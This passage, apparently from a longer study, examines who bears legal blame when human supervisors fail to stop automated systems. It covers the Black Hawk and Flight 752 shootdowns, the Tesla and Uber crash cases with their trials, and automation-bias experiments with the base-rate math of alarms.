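Scott Snook, an Army officer and organizational researcher, gave the best-known explanation of the shootdown in his book *Friendly Fire* (2000). He wanted to explain how normal people in a well-equipped organization could produce such a result without anyone acting especially badly. He attributed it to "practical drift", in which each group gradually departs from written procedures because its own way of working suits its daily tasks better.

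Planners write rules assuming that all the groups will have to work closely together. In practice the groups often work separately, and some of the rules seem pointless, so people adapt them. The adaptations cause no trouble for months or years, which makes them seem safe. Then the groups do have to depend on each other, and each expects the others to be following the original rules.

According to GAO's review, the helicopters were transmitting an identification code meant for use outside the no-fly zone. Other Black Hawk pilots said they did this routinely and that nobody had told them it was wrong. The written rules also kept other aircraft out of the zone until fighters had searched it, but the Black Hawks were already there. Snook adds that helicopters habitually stayed on the radio frequency of the controller for traffic outside the zone, while the F-15 pilots talked to the controller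 for traffic inside it. Each controller could therefore think the Black Hawks were the other's responsibility.

If Snook is right, it is hard to compare Wang with a reasonable officer in his position, because the other officers in that position had drifted too. But a common practice can still be negligent, and drift doesn't fully explain the pilots' conduct. After the intercept that the pilots were slow to abandon, the director of operations had reminded the fighter units that the Airborne Command Element's word was final. This recent reminder restated the rule about consulting that officer, so the pilots had much less reason to think the rule was no longer enforced.

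### A radar turned by 107 degrees

Hours before Flight 752 took off on 8 January 2020, Iran fired missiles at American troops in Iraq to avenge the killing of General Qasem Soleimani. Iran's air defences were on high alert for an American response, but the authorities kept Tehran's main airport open. The Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a force separate from Iran's regular army, had stationed a Tor-M1 west of the city. The Tor-M1 is a vehicle that carries a radar and short-range missiles.

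Iran's Civil Aviation Organisation published a factual report in July 2020 and a final report in March 2021. According to the final report, the crew moved the Tor-M1 vehicle 100 metres at 4:54 that morning and introduced an error in its alignment with north. It then stayed on standby until 6:07, five minutes before the airliner took off. Standby prevented an accidental launch but left the crew little time to notice that the picture on the screen was wrong.

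Iran's first report put the radar's alignment error at 107 degrees, according to the South China Morning Post's *Iran blames misaligned radar shooting down Ukrainian jet*. Canadian investigators used 105. Janes (2020) writes that the crew thought the aircraft was approaching from 52°, roughly the south-west, when it was coming from the airport to the south-east. But 52° is north-east, the direction an aircraft arriving from the south-west would be flying, so the figure was probably the aircraft's apparent heading. Subtracting 107 degrees gives a true heading of 305°, roughly north-west, which fits an airliner that has just left that airport.

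This error removed the best reason for thinking the target was harmless. The military had cleared the flight for departure, according to WGBH's *Iranian report details chain of mistakes in shooting down Ukrainian passenger plane* (2020), but the screen showed the target nowhere near a departure route. A cruise missile might well come from an unexpected direction.

There were still signs that Flight 752 was an airliner. A misaligned radar gives false directions, but its readings of height, speed and distance can still be right. The plane was climbing through about 8,000 feet when its position signals stopped, and cruise missiles usually fly low. Iran's investigators said that the operator could have identified an airliner despite the misalignment, DW reported. The misalignment would also have shifted every other aircraft on the screen, so the crew could have found the fault by comparing a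 known flight's actual position with its position on the radar.

### Firing without an answer

The Tor-M1 crew tried to notify the air defence coordination centre within 30 seconds of detecting the target. WGBH reports that the centre never responded, but Janes reports that, according to the recordings, the message never arrived. If it had, the centre might have recognized the flight it had just cleared and worked out that the radar was misaligned. Iran's report blamed a transmission defect. According to Arab News, an Iranian general had earlier claimed that many communications were jammed that night.

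According to Iran's investigators, the procedure did not allow an operator to fire if he couldn't reach the centre. Silence from the centre should therefore have prevented a launch near Tehran, whereas in Iraq the AWACS crew's silence left the pilots free to attack. The operator fired anyway, then launched a second missile 30 seconds later after seeing that the target was still following the same path.

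Brigadier General Amir Ali Hajizadeh, who commanded the Guards' aerospace force, said soon after the shootdown that the operator had had ten seconds to decide. The gap between the two missiles was three times as long. The operator may have felt that waiting was dangerous, and a rule against firing without contact does carry a risk, because an enemy can stop the defences from firing by jamming the radio. The Air Force accepted a similar risk when it stopped Patriot batteries from firing in self-defence. But once commanders have chosen such a rule, an operator who breaks it can't easily say that he only did what the system required.

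Iran's final report identified the operator's actions as the primary cause. Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, called the report a cynical attempt to hide the truth. A Canadian government team objected to Iran's narrow focus on the operator in *Forensic's Factual Analysis of the Downing of Flight PS752*. Military experts told the team that a command post one level up would have been responsible for overseeing the unit, including the operator's actions. The team noted in the chapter *Command and Control Failures* that Iran's civil-military coordination centre had access to civilian radar and details of the flight. Iran did not show whether anyone had passed this information to the unit or its command post.

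The Canadian team found no evidence that Iran had planned to destroy the airliner. But its questions about command also matter to the operator's guilt, because an operator who has a list of departing flights and doesn't read it is much more culpable than one who never received a list.

### Ten convictions and a general who kept his post

In April 2023, the Iranian judiciary's news agency, Mizan, announced that a military court in Tehran had convicted ten members of the armed forces. The Tor-M1's commander received 13 years in prison and the other nine between one and three years. Mizan said the commander had fired without permission and against instructions. Iran did not name the ten.

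The association of victims' families rejected the trial as a sham that punished low-ranking people and spared senior officials. Many relatives believe Iran shot the aircraft down on purpose. The available evidence doesn't establish that, but the complaint about senior officials doesn't depend on it. Somebody above the operator left the airport open, and others were responsible for communications and for supervising the unit. Hajizadeh publicly accepted responsibility in January 2020 but kept his command until an Israeli strike killed him in June 2025.

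Iran's secrecy makes it difficult to judge the sentences. The organization that fired the missiles belongs to the same state that investigated the shootdown and ran the court, and outsiders can't check whether the evidence implicated more senior officials. The convictions may have been sound, and an operator who breaks a clear rule is still at fault even though his superiors escaped trial.

Canada, Sweden, Ukraine and the United Kingdom took Iran to the International Court of Justice in July 2023 under the Montreal Convention, a treaty against attacks on civil aviation. They allege that Iran failed to prevent the shootdown and then failed to conduct an impartial investigation and prosecution. The court could therefore end up assessing the Tehran trial. The four countries also brought a separate complaint to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN's aviation agency. ICAO's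 council decided in March 2025 that it had jurisdiction, and Iran appealed to the International Court of Justice in April. Both cases were still going on in January 2026, according to the *Statement by Prime Minister Carney on the National Day of Remembrance* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026).

Some relatives have turned to Canadian courts. Pavilons (2026), in *Nobleton man releases “Untold Story” of Flight PS752*, reports that Shahin Moghaddam, who lost his wife and son, was among the plaintiffs who won judgments in Ontario against Iran and senior officials over what he calls an intentional shootdown. He is also challenging the Canadian police's refusal to open a criminal investigation. In the first of the Ontario cases, a judge found in 2021 that the missile attack was intentional, but Iran didn't defend itself and the judge applied the civil standard of proof, which requires only that a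 claim be more likely true than not. A criminal court would need much stronger evidence of what the operator believed.

The families have also changed the rules for future investigations. Radio Farda, a Persian-language broadcaster, reports that ICAO has amended its standards to deal with conflicts of interest after a shootdown, for example by letting another country take over the safety investigation. The amendment becomes binding in November 2028.

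### Failing to warn and firing without permission

Firing without permission is easier to prove than failing to warn, because a prosecutor can use a launch record and show that no order came. In Wang's case, the Air Force had to establish which crew member should have spoken, what he should have noticed, and when his failure to speak became neglect. A navy or army could more easily hold supervisors to account if it named one person responsible for each veto and recorded what was on that person's display. This record would also protect a supervisor who never saw the warning.

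Proving that an operator broke a rule doesn't establish his state of mind. The Iranian operator presumably knew that he had no permission to fire, but he may have been certain that the target was a missile. In that case he knowingly disobeyed but didn't know he was risking an airliner. If he had doubts and fired anyway, he was reckless. His attempt to contact the centre is consistent with either possibility, because the procedure required him to report a target however sure he was. It would be more informative to ask him what he thought the target was and how he explained its climb.

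The Air Force accused Wang of neglecting a military duty, and the Iranian court punished people for a killing that it treated as unintended. Neither prosecution was for a war crime by omission, a charge that raises separate questions about a commander's duty to prevent attacks. A dereliction charge like Wang's is the closer precedent for a supervisor who sees a fault warning and lets an automatic weapon fire. That charge requires a duty that the supervisor could reasonably have known about, so an army that never explains when to use the veto may find it hard to convict anyone for not using it.

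## Drivers who ignored alerts from automated cars

Nobody appears to have stood trial for failing to stop an automated weapon, and the closest precedents involve cars. Drivers using Tesla's Autopilot, which steers and controls speed, must watch the road and take over when the system makes a mistake. Uber's safety drivers had the same duty in its self-driving test cars. Both groups were humans on the loop, and courts have had to decide how to divide the blame for a death between them and the company that built the system.

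A Tesla driver died in a crash near Williston, Florida, in 2016, so no court judged him, but investigators reconstructed how he had used Autopilot. Prosecutors charged the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a Florida jury divided the fault for a fatal 2019 crash between the driver and Tesla.

### Twenty-five seconds with hands on the wheel

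On 7 May 2016, Joshua Brown was travelling at 74 mph on a Florida highway, with Autopilot on, when a truck turned left across his path. His car went under the trailer, killing him. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes but doesn't assign legal fault, recovered the car's data.

According to NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017), Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the 41-minute trip. During that time it detected Brown's hands on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. It displayed "Hold Steering Wheel" seven times and followed six of those warnings with a chime, but it never reached the second, louder chime.

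Brown therefore didn't ignore the alerts, strictly speaking. He seems to have answered each one by touching the wheel, for less than four seconds on average, and then let go again. The alerts had nothing to do with the truck, which Autopilot never detected. A reminder to hold the wheel indicates that the driver may have stopped supervising, not that the car has detected a threat or a fault. The truck should have been visible to Brown for at least seven seconds, according to federal regulators cited by Fortune (2017), but he neither braked nor steered.

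Autopilot's design made it easy for a driver to stop paying attention. Above 45 mph, the first reminder came after one to five minutes without hands on the wheel, and at Brown's speed a car covers about six miles in five minutes. Touching the wheel restarted the sequence of alerts, no matter how many times the driver had already been through it. The system measured only the force on the wheel, so a driver could avoid alerts while looking at something else. Tesla's manual restricted Autopilot's steering to highways that traffic enters and leaves by ramps, but the software let Brown use it on a road where vehicles could turn across his path. Autopilot couldn't reliably detect that kind of traffic.

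The NTSB attributed the crash to the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with Brown's inattention "due to overreliance on vehicle automation". It also found that Autopilot's design had contributed by letting him disengage for so long. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which regulates vehicle safety, had found no defect. It tested whether the car's crash-avoidance systems performed as such systems were meant to, and at the time nobody designed them to brake for crossing traffic. The NTSB examined whether the whole arrangement kept the driver watching, which it can fail to do even when the car works as specified.

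Tesla changed the software that September so that, after three rounds of alerts, the car would switch off automatic steering for an hour or until the driver restarted the car. The NTSB wanted Tesla and other manufacturers to go further by preventing drivers from using such systems on unsuitable roads and finding a better way to tell whether drivers were paying attention.

### An alert a fifth of a second before impact

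On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. KPBS (2019) names the safety driver as Rafaela Vasquez. The timings below come from NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The car | Vasquez |
| --- | --- | --- |
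| 6 | Travelling at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognizes an emergency but holds off braking for one second, with no alert | Still looking down |
| 1 | Still holding off braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gradually | Looking at the road |
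| 0.02 | Hands over control | Starts to steer |

The alert came far too late, when the car was traveling at 40 mph and was about 12 feet from hitting Herzberg. Each time the software changed its classification of her, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it couldn't detect that she was walking into the car's path. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep false alarms from making the car brake violently. During that second, Uber relied on the safety driver to notice the danger without help.

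Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic brakes while its system was driving, partly because the two sets of radar might interfere. In Volvo's simulations, the warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and automatic braking alone would have kept the car from hitting Herzberg in 17 of 20 variations. The simulations assumed perfect sensors, so the real figure might have been lower.

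Vasquez could still have prevented the crash. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and respond, which is short but enough time to brake. Vasquez had been streaming a video throughout the trip. She had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including one continuous stretch of 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data contradicted her.

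Uber had given Vasquez little reason to think anyone would notice her distraction. Supervisors rarely reviewed footage from the cameras pointed at safety drivers, and five months before the crash the company had removed the second person from each car. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times under automation and had received an award for her performance. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and listed Uber's poor oversight of its drivers and its failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors.

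In March 2019, Sheila Polk, the county attorney reviewing the case, announced that she had found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide the following year. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Endangerment, the lesser crime, requires a guiltier state of mind than negligence. Under Arizona law, it means recklessly exposing someone to a substantial risk of imminent death or injury, even if nobody dies. Because a plea is partly a bargain, Vasquez's is not a court's finding about what she was thinking, but it does suggest how recklessness could apply to a supervisor who never saw the victim. Vasquez didn't know Herzberg was there, but she could have decided, many minutes earlier, to accept the danger of not watching the road.

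This matters for weapons that fire within seconds, because an operator with eight seconds to read a display may not have had time to decide to accept a risk, while one who spent the previous hour watching a film had ample time to decide.

### Two-thirds to the driver, one-third to Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee dropped his phone while driving his Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, and bent down to find it. Insurance Journal (2026) reports that the car ran through an intersection at about 62 mph. It hit a parked vehicle, which struck two people standing nearby. Naibel Benavides, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was badly hurt.

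McGee received 23 "strikeouts" in three months of owning the car, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). A strikeout suspends Autopilot after repeated warnings, much like the lockout Tesla introduced after the Williston crash. McGee often got around it by pulling over, shifting into park and then shifting back into drive. On his last trip, he had already had one strikeout and five audible warnings, and one more chime would have triggered another strikeout.

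As at Williston, those warnings were about the driver's attention, but one alert was closer to a fault warning. 66 seconds before the crash, while McGee was pressing the accelerator to exceed Autopilot's 45 mph cap, a dashboard message warned him that cruise control would not brake. The car then detected the stop sign, the end of the road, the parked vehicle and a pedestrian, but sounded no alarm and did not brake. Autopilot shut off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact, when McGee was about 150 feet away and looking at the floor.

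Tesla had strong evidence that McGee was at fault. He admitted that he knew the car wasn't self-driving and that watching for stop signs was his job. He would have had a clear view of the intersection for at least 1,000 feet, or about 11 seconds at his speed. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that he might have reached for his phone in a car without Autopilot, and other drivers had run the same stop sign without using Autopilot.

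The case against Tesla was that it had encouraged McGee to rely on the car and then let him keep doing so. McGee said he had believed the car would stop for a parked vehicle. Tesla had aired a commercial claiming that the person in the driver's seat was "only there for legal reasons", though there is no evidence that McGee saw it. The manual reserved automatic steering for highways with ramps, but the software still let drivers use it on a two-lane country road, two years after the NTSB had asked manufacturers to prevent such use. Tesla had also recorded McGee's misuse without significantly restricting his access.

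In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, but the jury could still assign him a share of the fault. Tesla's share of the compensatory damages was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*. If the combined $42.6 million is 33% of the total, the jury valued the whole loss at about $129 million.

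The jury then added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish a defendant, and ordered only Tesla to pay them. Tesla therefore owed nearly three quarters of the total, although it was assigned a third of the fault. Electrek (2026) reports that Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial. If an appeal court struck out only the punitive damages, Tesla would owe less than $60 million.

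In February 2026, Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla's appeal was still pending that autumn. The company argues that the driver's recklessness caused the crash, not a defect (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). A manufacturers' association supports Tesla, arguing that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The plaintiffs reply that the jury had enough evidence to find that Tesla misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*).

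Tesla's argument resembles the Air Force investigator's view that the F-15 pilots' mistake broke the causal link between the AWACS crew and the deaths in Iraq, and it has the same weakness. Tesla built the strikeout system because it expected drivers to stop paying attention, so it cannot easily claim that McGee's inattention was unforeseeable. Tesla argues more convincingly that McGee had pressed the accelerator himself, which made it less clear what the car should have done.

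### What an alert is worth in court

An ignored alert can be evidence against both the supervisor and the manufacturer. McGee's strikeouts made it hard for him to claim that he didn't know he had to watch the road. But Tesla also had a record of them, and a company that has logged 23 lapses by the same driver knows much more about that driver than one that has only printed a warning in a manual. The jury gave no reasons, so we don't know how much this affected its verdict. A military log of ignored warnings could likewise be evidence against both the operator who ignored them and the commander who left the operator at the console despite having access to the log.

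Vasquez was convicted even though the car did not alert her in time. Her job was to watch the road, and Uber's procedures required her to keep her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake, so she wasn't entitled to wait for an alert. But because she pleaded guilty, no court decided whether the late alert made her less culpable. In the civil case, the car's failure to alert the driver to obstacles it had already detected was part of the evidence against Tesla. So it seems a missing alert may make a manufacturer liable without excusing the supervisor.

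Civil and criminal courts differ most when a car's design encourages inattention. A civil jury can assign 33% of the fault to the designer and 67% to the driver, but a criminal court has to decide whether each defendant is guilty. If prosecutors charge only the supervisor, the designer's contribution can at most reduce the sentence. The NTSB found that Vasquez, Uber, the state of Arizona and Herzberg herself all contributed to the Tempe crash, but only Vasquez was convicted. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, so no jury divided the fault.

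The criminal outcome can still be right, because Vasquez had a simple duty and enough time to carry it out, and chose to do something else. But one conviction is a poor guide to where the problem was. People perform badly in experiments on long periods of monitoring, so a different safety driver in the same car, with the same software and the same unwatched cameras, might well have stopped paying attention too.

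### Why a soldier is not a driver

A driver in doubt can nearly always slow down. If braking for nothing does a hundredth of the harm of hitting a pedestrian, then by the formula used earlier, a driver should brake whenever the chance of danger is over about 1%. For an air defence crew facing a missile that would do nine times the harm of a mistaken shot, the chance that the shot was a mistake had to be over 90% before they should stop it. The same strength of evidence could therefore make a driver's failure to brake inexcusable but leave a soldier justified in letting the weapon fire.

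Drivers also choose whether to use the automation. McGee could have switched Autopilot off at any time and steered the car himself. A soldier may be ordered to leave an automatic mode on, and may be punished for disabling it. Vasquez's position was closer to a soldier's because she worked shifts under her employer's rules, but she could have pulled over or resigned. Orders don't excuse a soldier who stops watching, but they do shift responsibility for the choice of mode and the length of the watch towards whoever gave them.

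Combat stress makes it harder to compare these drivers with weapons operators. Vasquez and McGee lost concentration because nothing was happening, whereas the crew of the *Vincennes* were fighting gunboats while books fell around them in the command centre. The car cases are therefore most useful for judging the long, dull hours before an attack, when an operator might stop checking the screen or forget which mode is on. They offer little help in judging an operator who watched the screen intently but misread it.

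In the United States, at least, a court could not easily divide fault for a military death as the jury did in *Benavides*. The Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows people to sue the government for its employees' negligence, excludes claims arising from combat in wartime. The Supreme Court held in *Feres v. United States* (1950) that service members can't use the Act to sue over injuries connected with their service. Weapon makers have their own defences. Relatives of the airmen killed by Patriot missiles would have struggled to get a jury to divide the fault among the crew, the Army and the software. Courts-martial and administrative penalties remain available, but they can only punish an operator, not make an army pay damages for its share of the fault.

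## Experiments on people who monitor machines and warnings

The lapses of two drivers, Vasquez and McGee, don't show how most people would have done in the same seat. Psychologists have tested this by giving many people the same imperfect machine and counting how often they catch its mistakes. Most of the experiments simulated cockpits rather than weapons, but the participants, like a weapon's supervisor, had to notice when the machine was wrong and act on other evidence.

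Psychologists call it an omission error when a person misses a problem because the machine gave no alert, and a commission error when a person follows the machine's wrong instruction. These terms are easy to confuse with legal ones. If a supervisor believes a false "missile" symbol and lets the weapon fire, a psychologist would call that a commission error, but a lawyer would call the failure to stop the weapon an omission.

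### Students with an unreliable aid

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published one of the best-known experiments in 1999. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes how 80 students each flew eight simulated flights of a little over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching a map and four gauges. When a gauge went into the red, they had ten seconds to press a button, only two seconds more than the supervisor had against the fast missile in the earlier example.

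Half the students had an automated aid that displayed prompts telling them what to do. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong but that the gauges and map were always correct. During the 100 events, the aid gave no prompt for six that needed a response and gave a wrong instruction for six others.

| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Missed, of the 6 events without a prompt | 2.44 | 0.18 |
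| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | Not applicable |
| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) reports that students with the aid missed 41% of the events it failed to announce, while those without it missed only 3% of the same events. The aided students also followed the aid's six wrong instructions about 65% of the time, although the correct reading was on the same screen. Only one of them followed none, and 23% followed all six.

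The aid still improved the total score. Students with the aid made about 11 fewer mistakes on the 88 events where it worked, and about 6 more on the 12 where it failed. If each mistake the aid caused did twice as much harm as each one it prevented, the students would have done better without it.

The students relied on the aid even though they underrated it. On average they thought it announced 81% of events, when it announced 94%. This matters for blame because a supervisor can believe a machine is often wrong and still not suspect an error in the case at hand. Students who said the aid let them off-load responsibility tended to follow more of its wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66). But they answered that question after the flights, so some may have been describing what they had just done.

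### Pilots and a false engine fire

Professionals made mistakes similar to those of students earning course credit, who have little reason to care about a simulated gauge. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998) tested pilots of aircraft with electronic cockpit displays. According to Aviation Today, while preparing the pilots for simulated flights, the researchers reminded them of five signs of an engine fire besides the warning message. When a false fire message appeared, nearly all of them shut down the engine. Afterwards, the pilots said that the message alone wasn't enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running.

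By their own standard, the pilots should have checked before shutting down an engine. They knew the rule and didn't apply it, so a supervisor's ability to recite a procedure in training is weak evidence that he will follow it when an alarm sounds. An immediate shutdown might be defensible if there were no time to check, because shutting down one healthy engine may do much less harm than letting a fire burn.

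Mosier and colleagues also found that when the pilots described their decisions, they were likely to "remember" expected cues that hadn't been there. A supervisor who testifies that he checked a second display may therefore be honest but wrong, as the *Vincennes* sailors apparently were about the airliner's altitude.

In the same experiment, holding pilots accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more and made fewer errors, but careful people may be more likely to feel that way. The lack of effect is a reason to doubt that the threat of prosecution would make supervisors more vigilant, although answering to a researcher is much milder than facing a court-martial.

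A pilot who looks at the instruments can still miss a contradiction between them. Mosier (2009), in *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, explains that modern cockpits layer their information, and that its meaning can depend on the selected mode. Before an Airbus A320 crashed into a mountain near Strasbourg, its pilots apparently wanted to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees but seem to have been in the wrong mode, in which "-33" meant 3,300 feet per minute. Mosier argues that catching such inconsistencies takes deliberate analysis rather than intuition. A weapons supervisor with eight seconds has little time for that, so anyone who claims that the evidence was "available" should specify whether it was on the screen and what the supervisor had to know to understand it.

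### What made supervisors better

In another experiment in Skitka's NASA report, 48 students worked alone and 96 worked in pairs, and adding a second person made no significant difference to how many events they missed. The participants missed about 31% of the events that the aid failed to announce. If two people each missed 31% independently, both would miss the same event only about 10% of the time. The co-pilot in each pair also had multiplication problems to do, and each member may have left the watching to the other. A Patriot compartment also has two soldiers, each with other work to do.

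Some students learned that they must verify every instruction, and some saw the word "Verify" beside each one. Neither measure significantly reduced errors, so an army that only tells its crews to verify hasn't done much to prepare them. Explaining automation bias did reduce one of the two kinds of error it causes. Students who learned about both kinds followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those with ordinary training. That's about a third fewer but still more than two in five, and the explanation didn't help them notice events that the aid had missed.

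*Exploring the Impact of Automation Bias and Complacency on Individual Criminal Responsibility* (Coco, 2023) cites a 2010 review by the psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey as evidence that automation bias and complacency affect experts as well as novices, and that either can be unconscious. Both are more common when people have to do manual tasks while monitoring a machine. Coco adds that people trust the machine more when they have less to do themselves and when it has worked well for a long time.

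Making a weapon more reliable can therefore make it harder to supervise. The aid in Skitka's experiment failed on 12 of 100 events, so the students had regular practice with its mistakes. If a weapon makes a mistake in only one engagement in 1,000, most supervisors will never see one outside a simulator. The weapon may still be safer overall, but its record gives little reason to expect a supervisor to catch a mistake when it happens.

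A supervisor may fail to look at a second display, look at it without taking it in, or dismiss what it shows. All three look the same to an observer, but only the supervisor who understood the contradiction and dismissed it clearly had a chance to recognize the danger. An eye-tracking camera might show that someone never looked, but it couldn't easily distinguish failing to take in the display from dismissing it.

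### West Point cadets and the general public

Few experiments have tested automation bias on military tasks. Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries. Participants identified an aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly too reluctant to take an algorithm's advice. Those with a little more experience tended to rely on it too much, and this bias levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The results suggest that a short introduction to an AI system could make operators worse at supervising it, by making them more confident without teaching them how the system fails.

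The authors surveyed the public partly because they saw no reason to expect military personnel to do the identification task differently. A later paper, *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), casts doubt on that assumption. It reports an experiment in which 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task in May 2025. Compared with 702 members of the public of similar age and education, the cadets were less prone to automation bias, and their trust matched the quality of the advice better.

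The cadets' military and AI education may explain the result, but the authors say they can't prove it. The public survey was also at least 22 months older, and people became much more familiar with AI in that time. Fewer than half of the cadets invited took part, and the more conscientious ones may have been more likely to volunteer. Even so, the experiment is a reason to doubt that automation bias is equally strong regardless of training. If education does reduce it, an army that puts an untrained soldier at the console bears more of the blame for any resulting harm.

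A survey provides much less evidence about whether anyone can stop a weapon in time. The cadets gave an answer, read some advice and decided whether to change their minds. A supervisor on the loop has to notice a problem without being asked, perhaps after hours in which nothing has gone wrong.

People can also trust a machine too little, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. Kahn and colleagues cite the *Vincennes*, writing that Aegis correctly identified the airliner and the crew rejected its output. Fogarty's data tapes support only the narrower claim that the crew had the correct altitude on a console and didn't use it.

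### Ten false alarms for every real one

Fitting a weapon with an alarm can help a supervisor notice an error. Suppose that 1 engagement in 1,000 is faulty, meaning the target is not a threat. An alarm goes off in 99% of faulty engagements and, by mistake, in 1% of correct ones. The table compares this alarm with one that goes off by mistake in only 0.01% of correct engagements. All the figures are illustrative.

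| Out of 100,000 engagements | False alarm rate of 1% | False alarm rate of 0.01% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty engagements | 100 | 100 |
| Real alarms | 99 | 99 |
| Sound engagements | 99,900 | 99,900 |
| False alarms | 999 | 10 |
| Chance that an alarm means a fault | 9% | 91% |

The alarm with the 1% rate gives the right result in 99% of both faulty and sound engagements, but sound engagements are so much more common that it produces ten false alarms for every real one. Each alarm therefore has a 91% chance of being false, and the chance that a supervisor's first ten alarms are all false is 39% (0.91^10).

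In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, student pilots did a tracking task while alerts warned them of possible collisions with other aircraft. As more of the alerts became false, the pilots complied with them less often, and their tracking improved. Ignoring poor alerts left them more attention for flying, which was also part of their job. But a supervisor who has learned to dismiss alerts may dismiss a real one without checking anything.

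A designer can't get the better alarm just by making the existing one less sensitive. A standard model assumes that readings from sound and faulty engagements each follow a bell curve, and that the alarm sounds when a reading passes a cut-off. In this model, raising the first alarm's cut-off until its false alarm rate fell to 0.01% would reduce the share of faults it catches from 99% to about 82%. When the alarm sounded, the chance of a fault would be 89%, but the drop in detection would be serious because Skitka's students missed many of the events that their aid didn't announce. Catching 99% of faults at the lower false alarm rate would require better sensors or software.

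### When an alarm should stop the weapon

The formula used earlier for stopping an engagement also shows when to act on an alarm. With *C<sub>m</sub>* for the cost of a missed threat (earlier *R*) and *C<sub>w</sub>* for that of a wrongful strike (earlier *W*), the supervisor should abort when the probability of error exceeds

*C<sub>m</sub>* / (*C<sub>m</sub>* + *C<sub>w</sub>*).

| Relative costs | Abort above | Alarm means 9% | Alarm means 91% |
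| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed threat costs 9 times as much | 90% | Let it fire | Abort, narrowly |
| Equal costs | 50% | Let it fire | Abort |
| Wrongful strike costs 9 times as much | 10% | Let it fire, narrowly | Abort |
| Wrongful strike costs 20 times as much | 4.8% | Abort | Abort |

With the poor alarm, a supervisor who has no other evidence should usually let the weapon fire. He should abort only if a wrongful strike would do a little over ten times as much harm as a missed threat, as it might if the target is either a full airliner or a missile headed for an empty runway. With the good alarm, he should abort unless a missed threat would do almost ten times as much harm as a wrongful strike.

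These results change with the conditions. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, set out a formula for the best cut-off that depends on how common the event is as well as on the costs. In the notation used here, a supervisor should abort when

*L* > [(1 − *P*) / *P*] × (*C<sub>m</sub>* / *C<sub>w</sub>*),

where *P* is the share of engagements that are faulty and *L* is how many times likelier the evidence is in a faulty engagement than in a sound one. For the poor alarm, *L* is 99% divided by 1%, or 99. If only 1 engagement in 1,000 is faulty, (1 − *P*) / *P* is 999, which swamps the alarm unless a wrongful strike is very costly. But beneath a busy return route for friendly aircraft, perhaps 1 engagement in 20 would be faulty. The same alarm would then mean an 84% chance of a fault, and a crew that had learned to ignore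 it elsewhere would be making a serious mistake.

A second piece of evidence can have a similar effect. Suppose the alarm sounds at the usual 1-in-1,000 rate, and the target is climbing in a way that is 50 times more likely in a faulty engagement than in a sound one. If the two signs are independent, the chance of a fault rises from 9% to 83%. A poor alarm can therefore be very useful as a signal to check other evidence, if the supervisor has time.

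Douer and Meyer also tested a measure of how much a person contributes to a decision that a machine helps to make. They define a person's causal responsibility as the share of uncertainty about the person's action that remains once the machine's output is known. The formula is *H*(*X*|*Y*) / *H*(*X*), where *X* is the person's action, *Y* is the machine's output and *H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If an alarm sounds half the time and the supervisor follows it 90% of the time, whether it sounds or stays silent, the supervisor's causal responsibility is 47%. It falls to 8% if the supervisor follows the alarm 99% of the time, and to zero if the supervisor always follows it.

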